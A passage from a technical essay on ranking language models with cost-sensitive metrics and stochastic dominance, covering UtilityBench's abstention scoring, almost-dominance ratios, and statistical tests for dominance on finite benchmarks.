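A single L penalizes a wrong drug dose and a wrong film title equally. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Half are answerable questions from 17 existing datasets, in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions with missing information or contradictory premises, where the right response is to decline. A correct answer earns 1 point, and so does declining an unanswerable question. Declining an answerable one loses 2 points in the main analysis, since the user may then need help from customer support or another system.

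To set the costs, the researchers showed language models four questions at a time. The models picked the questions where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. At least two models judged each of the 18,750 sets, and others joined in when the first two disagreed. The researchers then converted the choices into relative costs with a Bradley–Terry model, the kind that Arena fits to its votes. A question about treating hand tremors has a cost of 14.56, and one about the body symmetry of an obscure organism has a cost of 0.91.

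Such comparisons determine only the ratios between costs. The researchers therefore set the scale by fixing the median cost at 2, citing evidence that people weigh monetary losses about twice as heavily as gains. On that scale, the costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1.

Twenty-five master's and doctoral students then judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The rank correlation between their ordering and the models' was 0.71. This correlation might have reflected only broad differences between kinds of question, such as medical questions mattering more than trivia, so the researchers shuffled the models' costs among questions of the same type from the same source. None of 9,999 shuffles gave a correlation as high. This is good evidence for the order of the costs, at least as students judge them, but weaker evidence for their ratios and no evidence about the unit.

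The benchmark's main metric, UtilityAUC, is an area under a curve. The calculation starts by treating every response as an abstention. It then restores the model's actual responses in order of confidence, records the average utility at each stage, and averages across the stages. Finally, it rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible value and 1 the best. In the main comparison, the researchers had no confidence figures, so they gave every answer the same confidence and every refusal a lower one. With those inputs, UtilityAUC depends only on a model's average utility and how many questions it answers.

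Lei and colleagues compared 20 models this way, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 74.97%, but ranked fourteenth on UtilityAUC, with 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first on UtilityAUC, with 0.823, although it was tenth in accuracy, with 61.72%.

Calculating a switch point for these two models requires their wrong rates on answerable questions, which can be derived from other published figures. The two halves of the benchmark are the same size, so the overall answer rate is the average of the answer rates on the two halves.

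| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions answered | 67.44% | 42.71% |
| Share of unanswerable questions answered | 100 − 62.44 = 37.56% | 100 − 91.88 = 8.12% |
| Share of answerable questions answered | 2 × 67.44 − 37.56 = 97.32% | 2 × 42.71 − 8.12 = 77.30% |
| Correct, of answerable questions (c) | 74.97% | 61.72% |
| Wrong, of answerable questions (w) | 97.32 − 74.97 = 22.35% | 77.30 − 61.72 = 15.58% |

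The switch point is (74.97 − 61.72) / (22.35 − 15.58) = 13.25 / 6.77, or about 1.96. If every error carries the same penalty and a refusal carries none, Sol is the better choice on answerable questions when L is below about 2.

Penalizing refusals raises the switch point substantially. Gemini declined 22.70% of the answerable questions and Sol declined 2.68%. With a refusal penalty of 2, that difference adds 40.04 points to Sol's lead and raises the switch point to (13.25 + 40.04) / 6.77, or about 7.9. On answerable questions, a refusal penalty R has the same effect on the ranking as replacing the wrong-answer penalty L with (L − R)/(1 + R). The benchmark's median wrong-answer penalty and default refusal penalty are both 2, which makes this value zero. A wrong answer then loses no more points than a refusal, so a model that can identify a question as answerable should always guess. The same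 is true for every question with a wrong-answer penalty of 2 or less, which is half the benchmark.

Sol's low rank is therefore due in large part to the unanswerable questions, of which it answered 37.56% and Gemini 8.12%. With L = 1 and no penalty for refusing, Sol leads Gemini by 6.48 points on answerable questions and trails by 58.88 on unanswerable ones. Sol is the better choice only if fewer than about one in ten of users' questions are unanswerable. Half of UtilityBench's questions are unanswerable, which seems high for most deployments.

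Turning on reasoning produced a similar split. The researchers tested it on four models. For three of them, the published rates imply that reasoning led to more correct answers and fewer wrong ones on answerable questions, so on those questions the model with reasoning first-order dominates the same model without it. But all four models answered more of the unanswerable questions with reasoning on. The net change in UtilityAUC ranged from −0.057 to +0.033.

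Lei and colleagues also varied the refusal price from 0 to 64 while holding the responses and error costs fixed. The ranking of the 20 models hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, but larger changes began at 8 and became substantial from 16. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is even more cautious than 3.6 Flash, was near the top at a price of 0 and fell as the price rose, while Sol climbed. The stable ranking between 0.5 and 4 makes the default price of 2 look like a safe choice, but this experiment did not test the unit of the error costs.

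UtilityAUC is a single number based on one cost scale, so someone who thinks all errors are five times as serious could rank the models differently. That person can still use the relative costs. For each model, let W be the average relative cost of its errors over all questions, counting zero for each question where it made no error. On answerable questions with no penalty for refusing, the score is c minus a multiple of W, and evaluators disagree only about the multiple. The two conditions and the switch point then still apply, with W in place of w. A benchmark would need to publish only one more figure, W, for each model.

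### Curves instead of points

Deployers can also change how readily a model answers. In UtilityBench, an instruction to answer only when confident raised UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13 for the four models tested, which is comparable to the 0.09 gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Sol. The switch point between two models therefore depends on their prompts. Confidence figures give finer control, because a deployer can discard answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, and each threshold gives a different pair of values for c and w. Ranking responses by the models' own stated confidence improved UtilityAUC in all ten comparisons that Lei and colleagues made, across five models.

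Researchers in other fields have long compared curves of this kind. For a test that sorts cases into positive and negative, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged, at every threshold. One test has ROC dominance over another if its curve is never below the other's. Whatever threshold is used on the second test, some threshold on the first catches at least as many positives with no more false alarms. The first test is therefore at least as good for every ratio of error costs and every proportion of positives, provided each user sets the threshold to suit their own costs.

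When the curves cross, no test is best for everyone. Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett showed in 2001 that the tests on the convex hull, the outer boundary of all the curves, are the ones that can be best for some combination of costs and proportions. A test below the hull is never the best choice, even if no single rival dominates it. With w on the horizontal axis and c on the vertical, Claude Opus 5.5 lies almost exactly on the line between Fable and Carbon, which is why its status was hard to settle. Many researchers summarise an ROC curve by the area under it. David Hand pointed out in 2009 that this amounts to averaging over possible costs with weights that depend on the test, so the weights differ between tests with different score distributions.

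Chris Drummond and Robert Holte proposed cost curves, which put the costs on the horizontal axis so that switch points are visible as crossings. The same can be done for the three outcomes here. Dividing c − Lw by 1 + L does not change the ranking at any given L. With t = L/(1 + L), the result is

(1 − t)c − tw

Each model is now a straight line from c at t = 0 to −w at t = 1, and the chart covers every L from zero upwards. One model first-order dominates another if its line is at least as high at both ends. For second-order dominance, the line must be at least as high at the midpoint and the right-hand end. t is also the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. On UtilityBench's answerable questions, the lines for Sol and Gemini cross at t = 0.66.

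In medicine, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 for tests that help doctors decide whom to treat. They ask how likely a disease must be before a doctor would act. A doctor whose threshold for ordering a biopsy is a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats the harm of an unnecessary biopsy as one ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by the odds at the doctor's threshold. This formula has the same form as c − Lw, with those odds as L.

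Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, one rule sends 200 for biopsy and finds 60 cancers, while another sends 300 and finds 75. The second finds 15 more cancers but leads to 85 more unnecessary biopsies. The switch point is 15/85, or about 0.18, which corresponds to a threshold of 15%. A doctor with a threshold of 10% prefers the second rule, and one with a threshold of 20% prefers the first. A cautious doctor may well want a low L, because doing nothing can mean missing a cancer. Limiting the class to L of 1 or more seems natural for a model that can decline a question, but it would exclude almost every doctor who uses such a test.

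A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold and includes two simple policies for comparison, treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero, just as a model that declines every question scores zero. On AA-Omniscience, declining every question scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 once L exceeds about 3.1.

Murphy diagrams extend the idea to forecasts. Suppose a user acts whenever the forecast probability of an event exceeds a threshold t. The user loses t by acting when the event does not happen, and 1 − t by failing to act when it does. The diagram plots the average loss at every t. Werner Ehm, Tilmann Gneiting, Alexander Jordan and Fabian Krüger showed in 2016 that, under mild conditions, every scoring rule that gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs is a weighted combination of these losses. The losses serve the same purpose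 as the capped evaluators in second-order dominance. A forecaster whose curve is nowhere higher than a rival's does at least as well under all such rules. If the curves cross, which forecaster does better can depend on the rule. The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, is twice the area under the curve and weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

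## Can extreme attitudes to risk be set aside?

B's zero would stop it from dominating A even if B scored 10 on its other nine tasks. *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002) makes the same point with money. Option X pays a million dollars with 99% probability and nothing otherwise, while option Y pays one dollar for certain. Neither dominates the other, even in the second-order sense, because an evaluator who counts only the first dollar gets an expected utility of 0.99 from X and 1 from Y. Leshno and Levy doubt that anyone would really take the dollar. They propose removing such utility functions from the class, and call the resulting rule almost stochastic dominance.

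### Measuring the violation

Line up the sorted scores of D and C. C is ahead by one point at the lowest position, and D is ahead by six points in total over five others. The area-based violation ratio for D over C is the share of the total gap that counts against D:

e = points against / (points against + points for) = 1/(1 + 6) = 1/7

On a plot of the cumulative shares F_D and F_C, the same number is the area between the curves where F_D lies above F_C, divided by the total area between them.

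The ratio determines which evaluators must agree. Marginal utility is the value an evaluator places on one more point at a given score. Among evaluators whose largest marginal utility is M and smallest is m, the one most hostile to D values the point that D loses at M and the six points it gains at m, so D stays at least level if 6m ≥ M. In general, by Leshno and Levy's theorem, X has at least as high a mean utility as Y for every evaluator whose M is at most (1/e − 1) times m, and any higher limit would include someone who disagrees. For D over C, the limit is 6.

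| Comparison | Points for | Points against | e | Largest allowed M/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 5 | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| D over C | 6 | 1 | 0.14 | 6 |
| B over C | 14 | 4 | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| B over D | 9 | 4 | 0.31 | 2.25 |
| B over A | 10 | 5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| A over D | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the million-dollar example, the limit is about 99 million, so someone could choose Y only if they value the first dollar at least that many times as much as some later dollar.

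Evaluators outside the limit may still agree with the verdict. With exponential utility on a scale from 0 to 10, M/m = exp(10a), which reaches 6 at a = 0.18, but evaluators with this utility still prefer D to C until a is about 0.44. The limit is stricter because it also has to cover utility functions that place a high value on exactly the step from 3 to 4.

### The average returns

The points for X minus the points against it equal X's total score minus the other model's. X therefore has the higher mean exactly when the points for it exceed the points against it, which is also when the area ratio e is below one half.

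Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, express the relation through the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average gap between the sorted scores:

e = ½ × (1 − lead in mean score / average gap)

B leads A by 0.5 on average and the average gap is 1.5, which gives 1/3 again.

A lenient threshold thus brings back the ranking by mean. At e = 0.4, the mean decides every pair in the table except A and D, whose means are equal. This happens because M may be at most 1.5 times m, which leaves only evaluators who are close to risk-neutral. A claim of almost dominance therefore means little without its threshold. The rule also cannot place A above B at any threshold below one half.

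### Squaring the gaps

*An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2017) introduced a different ratio, which machine-learning researchers often use. It squares each gap between the sorted scores before adding them up, so the denominator is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the distributions. The numerator is, apart from a factor of two, the squared distance from the observed pair of distributions to the nearest pair that satisfies first-order dominance. Del Barrio and colleagues also worked out how the ratio behaves in large samples, which a significance test requires. They noted that no such result was available for Leshno and Levy's version.

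Squaring reverses the result for A and B. B trails A once, by five points, which counts as 25. It leads eight times, twice by two points and six times by one, which counts as 14 in total. The squared ratio for B over A is 25/39, or about 0.64, which favours A.

That looks like caution about bad outcomes, but the squaring responds to a large gap anywhere in the list. Turn the scale upside down, replacing each score x with 10 − x. A becomes model G and B becomes model H:

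- G: 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5
- H: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 10

The squared ratio for H over G is 14/39, or 0.36, which favours H even though G second-order dominates H. H's advantage comes entirely from a single 10. Del Barrio and colleagues show that, between two normal distributions, the one with the higher mean always has a squared ratio below one half, so this reversal cannot happen there. Reversals require lopsided distributions, which a model produces when it occasionally fails badly.

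Nitsure and colleagues use the squared ratio for language models and add a second-order version, which squares the gaps between integrated quantiles. This version correctly ranks G above H. Its value for B over A is 0.585, which again favours A. Unlike the area ratio, neither squared ratio has a theorem showing whose preferences it represents, so a reader cannot tell which evaluators are supposed to agree when a model passes at 0.25.

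### A small violation is not an order

In July 2026, Müller and Wiesel argued in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* that measuring a deviation from dominance does not by itself define an order. An order must be transitive, meaning that if Y ranks above X and Z ranks above Y, then Z ranks above X. A rule that accepts every pair with a squared ratio below some threshold can violate transitivity.

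Their counterexample starts with X, which takes the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 equally often. Y is one point lower than X in 1% of cases, where X is 10, and one point higher in 10% of cases, where X is 50. The squared ratio for Y over X is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10) = 1/11. Z is one point lower than Y in the same 1% of cases and one point higher in a different 10%, where X is 40, so the ratio for Z over Y is also 1/11. Compared with X, however, Z is two points lower in that 1% of cases, which squares to four, while each rise is still only one point. The ratio for Z over X is therefore 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20) = 1/6. With a threshold of 1/10, Y beats X and Z beats Y, but Z does not beat X.

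The area version gives 1/11 all three times. It is always transitive because it amounts to unanimity in a fixed class of evaluators. If all of them find Y at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, they all find Z at least as good as X. Müller and Wiesel also give a direct proof. The points against Z relative to X cannot exceed the sum of the points against Y relative to X and against Z relative to Y, while the gains in mean from these two steps add up exactly to the gain from X to Z.

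Müller and Wiesel write the limit as γ = e/(1 − e), the points against divided by the points for. γ equals m/M at the limit, so it is 1/6 for D over C. They prove that a small change in the scores raises γ only slightly. If D's lowest score fell from 3 to 2.5, for instance, γ would rise from 1/6 to 1/4. An arbitrarily small change can, however, destroy exact dominance.

The squared ratio can still be useful as a measure of distance from dominance, but it is a poor basis for a leaderboard, where readers assume that if the first model beats the second and the second beats the third, the first also beats the third.

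### Relaxing second-order dominance

Leshno and Levy also proposed an almost second-order rule. It applies to evaluators with concave utility functions whose curvature −u″, the rate at which marginal utility falls, varies by at most a factor of 1/e − 1. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample showing that the original condition on the distributions does not match this class.

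Models A and B provide another counterexample. The original condition counts the area against B only where B's accumulated shortfall is also larger, and requires B's mean to be at least as high as A's. For B over A, this gives 1/3, as before. The original condition therefore implies that every concave utility function whose curvature varies by no more than a factor of two favours B. But u(x) = 20x − x² has constant curvature and averages 90 for A and 86.7 for B, so it favours A.

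Tzeng and colleagues' corrected condition uses the areas between the shortfall curves S(t) and keeps the requirement on the mean. B has the larger shortfall for targets between 0 and 8, where the area between the curves is 2.4. A has the larger shortfall above 8, where the area is 0.75. The ratio for B over A is therefore 2.4/3.15, or 0.76, which is too high for any threshold below one half. A cannot almost dominate B either, because its mean is lower, so the pair stays unranked at all of these thresholds. The ratio for D over C is 0.23, which is low enough to meet a moderate threshold.

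The corrected ratio depends awkwardly on the range of the scale. Suppose the test's maximum were 20 instead of 10, with every score unchanged. A's shortfall would exceed B's by 0.5 at each target from 10 to 20. This would add 5 to the area in B's favour, and the ratio for B over A would drop to 0.29. Baíllo and colleagues note that on an unbounded scale the total area is infinite unless the means are equal. Anyone who reports this ratio for a benchmark has to state the range they used.

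*Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* raises a different objection, that the existing second-order conditions do not exclude extremely risk-averse utility functions. One such function is 20x − x², which has constant curvature but whose marginal utility falls from 20 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of 10. The paper proposes a condition that excludes such functions.

### Other ways to narrow the class

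A researcher can also choose a class of utility functions between the two standard ones, rather than removing extreme functions from both ends. *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance* (Müller, Scarsini and colleagues, 2017) develops a continuum of such orders for people who are mostly risk-averse but would accept some risks, for example to reach a target. Their marginal utility may rise with the score, but only up to a stated factor. If D's score of 10 were a 9, A would be three points ahead of D at the bottom and two points behind at the top. Everyone whose marginal utility never rises by more than half would then find A at least as good. With D's actual 10, A's lead at the bottom equals its deficit at the top, so A ranks above D only under full second-order dominance. *Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance* also defines orders between the two standard ones, but it limits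 risk-seeking relative to a benchmark person.

Third-order dominance narrows the class in the other direction, keeping only risk-averse evaluators whose marginal utility falls at a steady or slowing rate as scores rise. Suppose one model scores 4, 8, 8 and 8 and another scores 6, 6, 6 and 10. Both have a mean of 7 and a variance of 3, and neither second-order dominates the other. The second model third-order dominates the first because its outlier is a high score rather than a low one.

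Still higher orders restrict further derivatives of the utility function, but no order can rank A and B. Every order includes both the risk-neutral evaluator and the evaluator with a = 0.3, who disagree about the pair. Wang and Wu (2024) prove in *The reference interval in higher-order stochastic dominance* that above third order, the result can also depend on the interval of scores used as the reference.

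Jack Meyer's 1977 approach limits risk aversion, measured by −u″/u′, which equals a for exponential utility. It includes everyone whose risk aversion stays between a lower and an upper bound. The cumulative curves of A and B cross only once, with B worse below the crossing and better above it. As a result, everyone whose risk aversion never exceeds 0.126 finds B at least as good, and everyone whose risk aversion never falls below 0.126 finds A at least as good. B ranks first when the bounds are 0 and 0.1, and A ranks first when they are 0.15 and 0.4. With bounds of 0.05 and 0.2, the pair is unranked.

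So Meyer's method can rank the model with the lower mean first, which the area ratio cannot do. Leshno and Levy concede that Meyer's method is more intuitive, but they object that nothing indicates what the bounds should be, that there is no general closed formula, and that a positive lower bound excludes anyone who is risk-neutral over part of the scale. The first objection applies equally to their own e.

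### Choosing the threshold

Leshno and Levy state that e is determined subjectively and suggest an experiment to find it. The experimenter offers people one gamble that pays 9, 15, 30 or some larger top prize with equal probability, and another that pays 5, 20, 25 or 30. The experimenter raises the top prize until 95% of people choose the first gamble, then calculates the ratio at that point. With a top prize of 50, for example, the first-order area ratio is 5/34, which allows M to be 5.8 times m.

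Tzeng and colleagues cite later experiments as evidence that the rule corresponds to sets of non-pathological preferences. The 400 subjects chose between gambles, and the size of the outcomes made almost no difference. This is reassuring about investment decisions but is weak evidence about test scores, where a point may represent a clumsier sentence in one part of the scale and a deleted file in another. In the theory, "most" people means everyone whose marginal utility falls within a limit, and someone still has to find out how many evaluators that includes.

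UtilityBench's cost scale is based on weighting losses twice as heavily as gains, which gives a rough figure for M/m. An evaluator who treats a score of 5 as the break-even point, and values points below it twice as much as points above it, has M/m = 2 and is indifferent between A and B. A threshold above one third would exclude this evaluator, even though their attitude to risk is ordinary.

On tests that allow a model to decline, the threshold sets limits on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. With the three outcomes equally spaced, the two marginal utilities are L and 1. A threshold of 0.25 covers penalties from 1/3 to 3, and one of 0.05 covers penalties from 1/19 to 19. Of the two, only the 0.05 threshold covers the hospital with L = 10.

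This also shows how much the area ratio can understate agreement. On the AA-Omniscience figures, Gemini 4 Carbon gives 10 points fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 and about 17.4 points fewer wrong ones, so its area ratio is 10/27.4, or 0.36. Everyone with a penalty above about 0.57 prefers Carbon, including the hospital, but the ratio alone guarantees agreement only for penalties between about 0.57 and 1.74. When evaluators differ in one known respect, a deployer learns more from a range for that quantity than from e.

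The area ratio also depends on the numbers assigned to outcomes. If the benchmark recorded B's failure as −10 instead of 0, the ratio for B over A would rise from 0.33 to 0.60. First-order dominance doesn't change under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order, and *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) treats this property as highly desirable in a measure of departures from dominance.

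Del Barrio and colleagues describe one alternative, which is to measure the smallest share that must be trimmed from each distribution before one model dominates the other. For B to dominate A, the share is 10%, which removes B's zero and one of A's 8s. This figure is the same on every scale, but only because it ignores how bad the failure was.

Nitsure and colleagues regard the need for a threshold as a shortcoming, particularly when ranking many models, and use a relative comparison instead. For two models, this amounts to a fixed threshold of one half on the squared ratio, so the deployer no longer chooses the threshold.

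It seems better to publish the ratio and let whoever will bear the consequences choose the threshold. Baíllo and colleagues distinguish the minimum violation ratio, which is a property of the two distributions, from the acceptable ratio, which is a choice. *Almost Dominance* (2023) likewise defines, for each order, one coefficient that determines every threshold at which almost dominance holds.

### Is fear of catastrophe extreme?

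The case for excluding the most risk-averse evaluators is that their preferences commit them to choices few people would defend. Suppose one model scores 1 on every task and another scores 10 on all but one task in a million, where it scores 0. Neither model second-order dominates the other, but anyone who judges models by their worst score must choose the first.

Philosophers have studied a related question, whether tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes should control a decision. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers an agent who already faces background uncertainty, or risks that remain whatever the agent chooses. For such an agent, outcomes whose total probability is below a certain level cannot make one option dominate another, however large they are. The level depends on how wide the background uncertainty is. An agent who follows dominance alone may therefore disregard a sufficiently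 improbable catastrophe, though the result does not make it irrational to worry about one.

However, a preference that looks extreme on the score scale may be ordinary in terms of real costs. Suppose each point is worth $10 to a deployer, and any task that scores 0 also costs $100 in refunds. Over ten tasks, B is worth $100 more than A on the tasks where it leads, but its one zero costs $50 in lost points and $100 in refunds. A deployer who is risk-neutral about money would therefore prefer A by $50. A rule that dismissed this preference as extreme would mistake it for an attitude to risk, when it arises because the score scale leaves out the refunds.

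Leshno and Levy's rule also excludes the logarithm, one of the most familiar utility functions in economics. The logarithm has unlimited marginal utility near zero, so the rule excludes it at every threshold if the scale starts at zero. They admit that it is "rather subjective" whether to call some of the excluded functions extreme. This is a bigger problem for a medical or legal system, because the deployer may set the threshold while patients or clients suffer the failures.

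A deployer can distinguish caution from absolutism better by asking how rare failures must be for an evaluator to accept them than by limiting marginal utility. Suppose B's zeros became less frequent while its other nine scores kept their relative proportions. The evaluator with a = 0.3, who now strongly prefers A, would switch to B once zeros fell below about 4.6% of tasks. An evaluator who counts points only up to 5 would never switch, because A reaches 5 on every task and B would still fall short on some. That evaluator is making the same choice as the person who takes the certain dollar, and a deployer can reasonably exclude such a view from the class. But the evaluator who switches at 4.6% is making an ordinary trade-off, and using a threshold to exclude them would settle the disagreement only by removing one side of it.

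## Can a finite benchmark show that one model dominates another?

The examples so far have treated a list of scores as a model's true distribution. A real benchmark gives only a sample of that distribution, and the sample contains few of the worst outcomes, which can decide whether one model dominates another.

If a model fails each task independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate of a model that passes all n tasks is therefore about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 tasks. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 tasks with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

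This limit often makes it impossible to prove exact dominance. In the earlier example, A dominates C. If A also scored 0 on one task in 10,000, it would no longer have first-order or second-order dominance over C, because C never scores below 4. A test with 1,000 tasks would miss the zeros 90% of the time. A longer test might find them but could not rule out even rarer failures. For this reason, *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) concludes that samples cannot establish exact dominance.

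### What a test can reject

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data strongly contradict it. In their paper on *PySDTest*, a software package for dominance tests, Lee and Whang (2023) note that most such tests take "X dominates Y" as the null. Rejecting it shows that some evaluator in the class prefers Y. Failing to reject it shows only that the data contain no strong evidence against dominance, perhaps because the sample is small.

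A test can instead use the opposite null hypothesis, that X does not dominate Y. The advantage, as Davidson and Duclos point out in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, is that rejecting this null leaves dominance as the only possibility. Failing to reject it leaves open whether X dominates Y.

To call two models incomparable, a tester should reject both "X dominates Y" and "Y dominates X". To call X better for every evaluator in the class, the tester has to reject the null hypothesis that X does not dominate Y. If the tests support neither conclusion, the pair is unresolved.

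A third null is that the two distributions are identical. Rejecting it doesn't show that one dominates the other, because two distributions can differ by crossing, as those of A and B do. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering based on Stochastic Dominance*, nonetheless reject equality between two stocks and conclude that a dominance relationship exists.

### Testing a claim of dominance

Garry Barrett and Stephen Donald published a widely used test of the dominance null in 2003. With n tasks per model, it works as follows:

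1. At every score t, subtract F_Y(t) from F_X(t). For second-order dominance, subtract the average shortfalls instead.
2. Take the largest difference, which is the strongest evidence against X, and multiply it by √n.
3. Simulate the values this statistic would take if the two models had the same distribution.
4. Reject dominance if the actual statistic exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

Step 3 uses identical distributions because, of all the cases in which X dominates Y, they are the most likely to produce a large difference by chance. The tester can simulate them with a bootstrap, by pooling both models' scores and drawing two new samples from the pool with replacement.

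For small samples, we can run a similar test exactly by considering every way of dividing the twenty scores of A and B into two groups of ten. The largest difference against "A dominates B" is 0.5, at a score of 8, and only 3.6% of the divisions give a difference at least that large. The largest difference against "B dominates A" is 0.1, from B's single zero, and 80% of the divisions give one at least that large. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects the claim that A dominates B but does not reject the claim that B dominates A. Failing to reject the second claim does not show that it is true, and anyone who treated it as true would recommend B to every evaluator despite its zero.

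Even with more data, the test has little power to detect differences in the tail. For continuous scores, the largest difference must exceed about √(3/n) to be significant, so detecting a 1-percentage-point difference in failure rates takes about 30,000 tasks per model. Counting failures directly takes far fewer. If X fails on 1% of tasks and Y never fails, 500 tasks each will give about five failures to none. If the two models were equally reliable, the probability that all five failures would be X's is 1/32, or about 3%.

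Davidson and Duclos published an earlier test in 2000 that partly avoids this weakness. It divides the difference at each of several chosen scores by that difference's standard error, which is small in the tail. Lee and Whang also describe later tests that gain power by concentrating on the scores where the two distributions are close.

### Establishing dominance over part of the scale

To reject non-dominance, a tester needs evidence at every score, not just one. Davidson and Duclos restrict the claim to a range of scores chosen in advance. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) describes a simple version of the test, which divides the difference at each score by its standard error and uses the smallest result.

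Suppose A and C each attempt 1,000 independent tasks and their scores come out in the same proportions as before.

| Score t | F_A(t) | F_C(t) | Difference in A's favour ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

The smallest value, 4.7, is well above 1.645, the usual cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the tester can conclude that A first-order dominates C over scores from 4 to 7. Checking four scores needs no correction, because if A's true advantage were zero or negative at any one of them, the value there would exceed the cutoff at most 5% of the time.

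Neither model scored below 4, so conclusions about that range have to rely on the rare-failure bound. The full finding is that A is better from 4 to 7 and scores 3 or less on at most about 0.3% of tasks. A deployer can use this finding, and it is more accurate than saying only that A dominates.

Tests with only a few possible outcomes have no empty tail, so a finite sample can establish dominance. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon's second-order dominance over Claude Fable 5.1 depends on only two differences, a net score 8 points higher and a wrong-answer rate about 17 points lower. With 1,000 independent questions, those differences would be 2.5 and 11.9 standard errors, enough to establish dominance for the population those questions were drawn from.

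In *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance: Some Further Results*, Davidson extends the method to higher orders of stochastic dominance. He finds that bootstrap tests have considerably better error rates and power than those based on large-sample formulas.

### Testing almost dominance

Rare failures are less of a problem for almost dominance because they add little to the violation ratio when the scale is bounded. In the example of A and C, unseen scores of 0 on 0.3% of A's tasks would raise the area ratio from 0 to only about 0.02. A small ratio therefore does not rule out a rare catastrophe.

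The version most familiar in machine learning is the almost-stochastic-order test, which Rotem Dror and colleagues introduced to the field in 2019. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) provide software for it, *deep-significance*. The null hypothesis is that the squared violation ratio is at least some threshold τ. The software calculates the ratio from the two sets of scores, then resamples each set with replacement many times, recalculating the ratio each time. It then adds 1.645 times the standard deviation of the resampled ratios to the original ratio to get a 95% upper limit, ε_min. If ε_min is below τ, the first model counts as better.

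Ulmer and colleagues recommend τ = 0.2 after simulations with several distributions. When both samples came from the same normal distribution, the test wrongly declared a winner this often:

| Scores per model | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 21.6% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 17.0% |

The error rates at τ = 0.5 are far above 5% because the usual guarantee does not cover identical distributions, for which the distance is zero and the ratio is undefined. The stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to detect. With 20 scores per model and a true difference of a third of a standard deviation, the test failed to identify the better model 85% of the time, compared with 73% for an ordinary t-test.

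The sample in these studies is usually a set of training runs. *Kompetencer* (2022), a study of skill classification in Danish job advertisements, trained each model with five random seeds and used τ = 0.5, with a correction for multiple comparisons. Such a test compares how well training procedures work on average across runs. It provides almost no information about how often one finished model will fail on a user's prompt.

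Nitsure and colleagues apply almost-dominance tests to scores on individual prompts and prove a large-sample result for their second-order ratio. Their proof assumes continuous scores, so it does not cover a rubric with whole-number scores from 0 to 10.

Baíllo and colleagues test the area ratio, using the 95th percentile of its bootstrapped values as the upper limit. This limit is also the smallest threshold at which the data support almost dominance, so benchmark reports can include it alongside the ratio. In simulations with 1,000 to 50,000 observations per sample, the test needed more data to reach its stated error rate when the two distributions crossed in a thin tail. The score distribution of a model with rare failures would cross those of its rivals in such a tail.

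The ratio is also unstable when two distributions nearly coincide. When Baíllo and colleagues compared Spanish incomes in 2008 and 2010, the estimated ratio was very small but its upper limit was large. Publishing a small ratio without its upper limit could therefore mislead readers about closely matched models.

### Checking results as they arrive

All these tests assume that the tester fixes the number of tasks in advance. A tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that allow continuous checking.

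The method works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that X dominates Y. The tester starts with $1 and, before each task, picks a score z and stakes a fraction λ of the money. If X scores z or less and Y scores more than z, the money is multiplied by 1 + λ. If the reverse happens, it is multiplied by 1 − λ. Otherwise it stays the same. If X dominates Y, none of these bets favours the tester, whatever z and λ are.

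The running total is an e-process, a measure of evidence. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the total after every task and reject dominance as soon as it reaches $20.

The money grows fastest when the stake is λ = (p − q)/(p + q), where p is the probability that X scores z or less while Y scores more, and q is the probability of the reverse. Arnold and colleagues estimate this stake from earlier tasks and spread the money over many values of z, putting more on those where X has looked worst.

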